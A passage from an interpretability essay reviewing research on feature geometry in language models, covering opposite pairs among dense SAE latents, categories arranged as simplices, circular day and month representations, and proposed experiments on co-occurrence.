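The clearest opposite directions in language models belong to latents that are active unusually often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they looked for a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. They scored each pair by multiplying its encoder and decoder cosine similarities, so an exactly opposite pair scores 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and latents that were active less often generally scored lower. The researchers found the same trend in GPT-2, in several layers and in two SAE designs.

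Two identical latents would also score 1, because both cosines would be positive. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found scores near 1 only when both cosines were near −1.

They also tested whether the frequent latents are an artifact of SAE training. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no frequent latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect. So the activations themselves contain something along these directions that is active on many tokens.

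Each pair still has two possible explanations. The two latents could be unrelated, mutually exclusive features that share an axis, as in the toy model. Or they could be the two halves of one signed quantity. The latents in these SAEs are never negative, so the SAE needs one latent for values above the quantity's baseline and another, in the opposite direction, for values below it. The two latents would then be mutually exclusive because of how the SAE works, and their exclusion would not explain why the network uses that axis.

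The activations alone may not be enough to tell whether a model stores two features in opposite directions or one signed feature. In the toy model's antipodal pair, the hidden value is a − b, which is also a single signed number. An SAE would recover two opposite latents in either case.

The link between opposite directions and frequency is also consistent with two explanations. A quantity that the model always tracks would produce two latents that are active on many tokens, but the toy model also favors opposite directions most strongly for dense, mutually exclusive features.

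The latents' behavior is more informative, and for several pairs it suggests that the two latents together represent a single signed quantity. One pair's combined activation closely followed the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Another type of pair reconstructed most of the first principal component of the activations. A quantity such as uncertainty ranges from low to high, and nothing suggests that the network stored two unrelated features to represent it.

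Some pairs in the middle layers don't clearly fit either explanation. In one passage, one latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer, while in another passage the same two latents separated health care from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one end or the other of a pair's axis and had a second language model classify which topic the continuation resembled. For the pairs with the strongest effects, the second model rated only 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared the continuation with examples from the same passage, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction may indicate which of the current topics is active. If so, the topics at its two ends are mutually exclusive at any given token, but the network reuses the axis for new topics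 instead of assigning it to two fixed features.

For some pairs, the two explanations may be equivalent. One pair in an early layer separated most nouns, verbs and other content-bearing words from function words and proper nouns. If every word belongs to one side or the other, and only membership matters, "two exclusive features" and "one signed feature" describe the same variable.

A researcher could distinguish the explanations by moving an activation steadily from one end of the axis to the other. If the axis represents a signed quantity, the output should change in one consistent way throughout. If it represents two unrelated features, the first feature's effect should fade out near the middle and the second's should begin.

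The lack of opposite partners for most rare latents isn't strong evidence against the toy model. Opposite pairs on perpendicular axes can fit only two features per dimension, and this SAE has about seven latents per dimension. Sun and colleagues also explained fewer than half of the frequent latents. They note that latents often active together can span the right subspace without lining up with the network's own features. They add that some may be noisy sums of rarer features.

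### Categories as simplices

Many mutually exclusive features come in groups larger than two. An animal can be a mammal, a bird, a reptile or a fish, but only one of these. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied how such categories appear in Gemma and LLaMA-3. In the first version, from 2024, they derived that simple categories form simplices and tested their theory in Gemma on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

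A simplex generalizes a triangle to any number of corners, so four categories form a tetrahedron. In a regular simplex with k corners, the cosine between the directions from the center to any two corners is −1/(k − 1). This is −1 for two categories (the antipodal pair), −½ for three (the triangle from the first section), and only −0.09 for twelve.

A regular simplex is a perfect arrangement for mutually exclusive features in the ReLU output model, because every dot product between different directions is negative. But it uses more dimensions than the toy model needs. Twelve exclusive features occupy eleven dimensions in a simplex but only six as antipodal pairs, so a shortage of dimensions would favor a more compact arrangement than the simplex.

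*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work that offers another explanation for simplices, based on classification. Papyan and colleagues found in 2020 that the representations of different classes converge to the corners of a simplex in the final layer of classification networks. Zhao and colleagues later obtained a similar structure for language models by treating next-token prediction as classification with several partly correct answers. On this account, the simplex forms because the network has to tell the options apart, whether or not it is short of dimensions.

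Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the results on simplices and orthogonality are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and that random data gives similar results.

A short calculation supports the objection. Twelve unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal, so they are all about the same distance apart. If we subtract their average, the cosine between any two becomes about −1/11, the value for a regular simplex with twelve vertices. Twelve mutually exclusive features can therefore look the same as twelve unrelated ones. Park and colleagues claim that hierarchically related concepts, such as "dog" and "mammal", are orthogonal in a sense they define. This resembles the toy model's orthogonal placement of correlated features, but the same problem applies, because unrelated directions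 would also be nearly orthogonal by chance.

Subtracting the average direction from a set of mutually exclusive features can also hide how close they are. Suppose each month's direction is the sum of a component shared by all twelve months and an orthogonal component of equal length specific to that month, and the twelve specific components form a regular simplex. The cosine between two months is then about 0.45, but subtracting the average removes the shared component and leaves a cosine of about −0.09. The shared component can help the model predict the next word by raising the scores of all twelve months at once when the context calls for a month.

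The unit of analysis in this work is a single output word. Golechha and colleagues describe its starting point as the formula for next-word probability, which scores each word by the dot product of a context vector and that word's vector. Only one word can come next, but the study doesn't measure how often words occur together in text.

### Days and months in a circle

If unrelated directions form something close to a simplex, a group of features with a different arrangement is more informative. Days and months, for example, form circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found these circles by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and plotting the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. The days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in order in GPT-2,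 as did the days and months in Mistral 7B.

The fact that no two days of the week share a token can't explain why their features are arranged in order around a circle. Seven features can go around a circle in 360 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections. If the only relevant fact is that the days never share a token, all 360 are equally good. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders. Apollo Research made the related point that the days are notable for being in order, rather than for sharing a subspace or having high cosine similarity.

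One possible source of the order is calculation. Engels and colleagues gave three models problems such as "Two days from Monday is", with these results:

| Model | Weekday problems correct | Month problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

In Llama and Mistral, they then moved a day or month to a different position on its circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a different problem, so the two models use the circle for these calculations.

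But GPT-2 also has the circles, even though its scores are close to chance. Calculation also doesn't require calendar order. If the circle ran Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday, moving forward one day would still be a rotation by a fixed angle, so addition would work equally well. Both observations suggest that the order comes from something other than calculation, even if some models then use it to calculate.

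Word co-occurrence can supply the order, as it did for the months in the bag-of-words network. Karkada and colleagues count how often two words appear within a shared context window. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities, they define

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Mᵢⱼ is 0 if words i and j occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. In a word-embedding model with enough dimensions, the dot product between the two words' vectors is approximately Mᵢⱼ. Words that occur together more often than chance predicts therefore have vectors that point in similar directions.

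In the toy autoencoder, correlated features overlap because the layer has too few dimensions, and they become orthogonal as it gets wider. In the word-embedding model, the training objective rewards the overlap, so adding dimensions doesn't remove it. We can't tell which of these two processes produced the overlap in a language model just from finding related features close together.

Karkada and colleagues also use the theory to derive an open curve with ripples for sequences that don't wrap around, such as historical years. The curve's first two components would look like a horseshoe, so the circle of years in GPT-2 may actually be a horseshoe. They report that the predicted shapes closely match representations in both word embeddings and large language models.

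*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends the approach to symmetries other than those of a circle or line. In Bach's chorales, two chords occur together roughly as often after both are shifted in pitch or turned upside down as before, and this symmetry accounts for about 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence statistics. The predicted geometry appears in word embeddings of the chords and in ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences. The paper only suggests that the same rule might apply to large language models.

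### A ring or seven separate states

A circle in a plot can come from a continuous quantity or from a few separate points. Engels and colleagues noted that the days of the week cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. But they found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's representation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

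In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week, then moved activations around it in equal steps at an early layer. The model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Small changes to the activations also had the least effect near the seven days, and these insensitive regions extended inward and outward from the ring like spokes.

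They then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps. With sentences such as "It was 3 pm on Monday", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. The hour shifted the representation in the direction that the earlier study reported, but by no more than about 6 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted, while moving it in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. Weekdays in almost 50,000 excerpts of web text also fell into seven clusters.

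These results make a continuous ring unlikely, at least at the weekday token. They are consistent with seven mutually exclusive features whose directions lie in calendar order, much like the months in the bag-of-words network. This doesn't conflict with the arithmetic experiments, since a model can rotate from one discrete day to another without representing anything in between.

Whether the circle is one feature or seven overlapping features is partly a matter of definition. Engels and colleagues count a two-dimensional feature as reducible if rotating the axes splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Under this definition, seven mutually exclusive options at the corners of a simplex would count as separate features. The same seven options squeezed into a plane can't be split into seven parts, because a plane has only two perpendicular axes.

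Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add to the ambiguity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) concludes that SAEs tile a curved shape with "localized, partially redundant features". Overlapping latents for one region of a curve may therefore reflect how the SAE divides up the curve. The circles of days and months don't depend on SAEs, since they also appear when researchers apply PCA directly to a model's activations.

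### Predictions that remain untested

None of these studies compares different units of co-occurrence, such as the token and the passage, on the same features. A test could use pairs of features that often share a passage but never a token, such as the names of two months, and pairs that often share a token, such as "this word is a name" and "this word starts a sentence". If interference within one vector determines the angles between features, the second group should be closer to orthogonal than the first. If words acquire similar directions mainly by appearing in similar passages, co-occurrence by passage should predict the angles better than co-occurrence by token in both groups.

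It is also unclear how a language model's width affects the overlap between correlated features. These features should move apart as width increases if language models behave like the toy autoencoder, but much of the overlap should remain if the word-embedding theory applies. Researchers could test this by comparing language models of different widths trained on the same text. The models would need similar depth and training, because a wider model may also learn finer distinctions for other reasons.

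If a narrow model merges the features for two rare, strongly correlated properties, a classifier should be able to detect that at least one of the properties is present, but not which one. In a wider model, it should also be able to tell which one. Two equally rare but unrelated properties would provide a control, since the toy model tends to drop such features instead of merging them.

The prediction about opposite directions still lacks an example of two unrelated, mutually exclusive features on one axis. The frequent latents are the obvious candidates, but researchers would have to show that the two ends of the axis have separate causes and effects.

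Circular arrangements of features in large language models match patterns of co-occurrence in text, but this correlation does not show that co-occurrence causes the circles. To test the cause, researchers could train small language models on text altered so that the co-occurrence of months follows a different order, while leaving statements about date calculations unchanged. If the circle follows the new order, co-occurrence has the stronger influence, and if it keeps the calendar order, the date calculations do.
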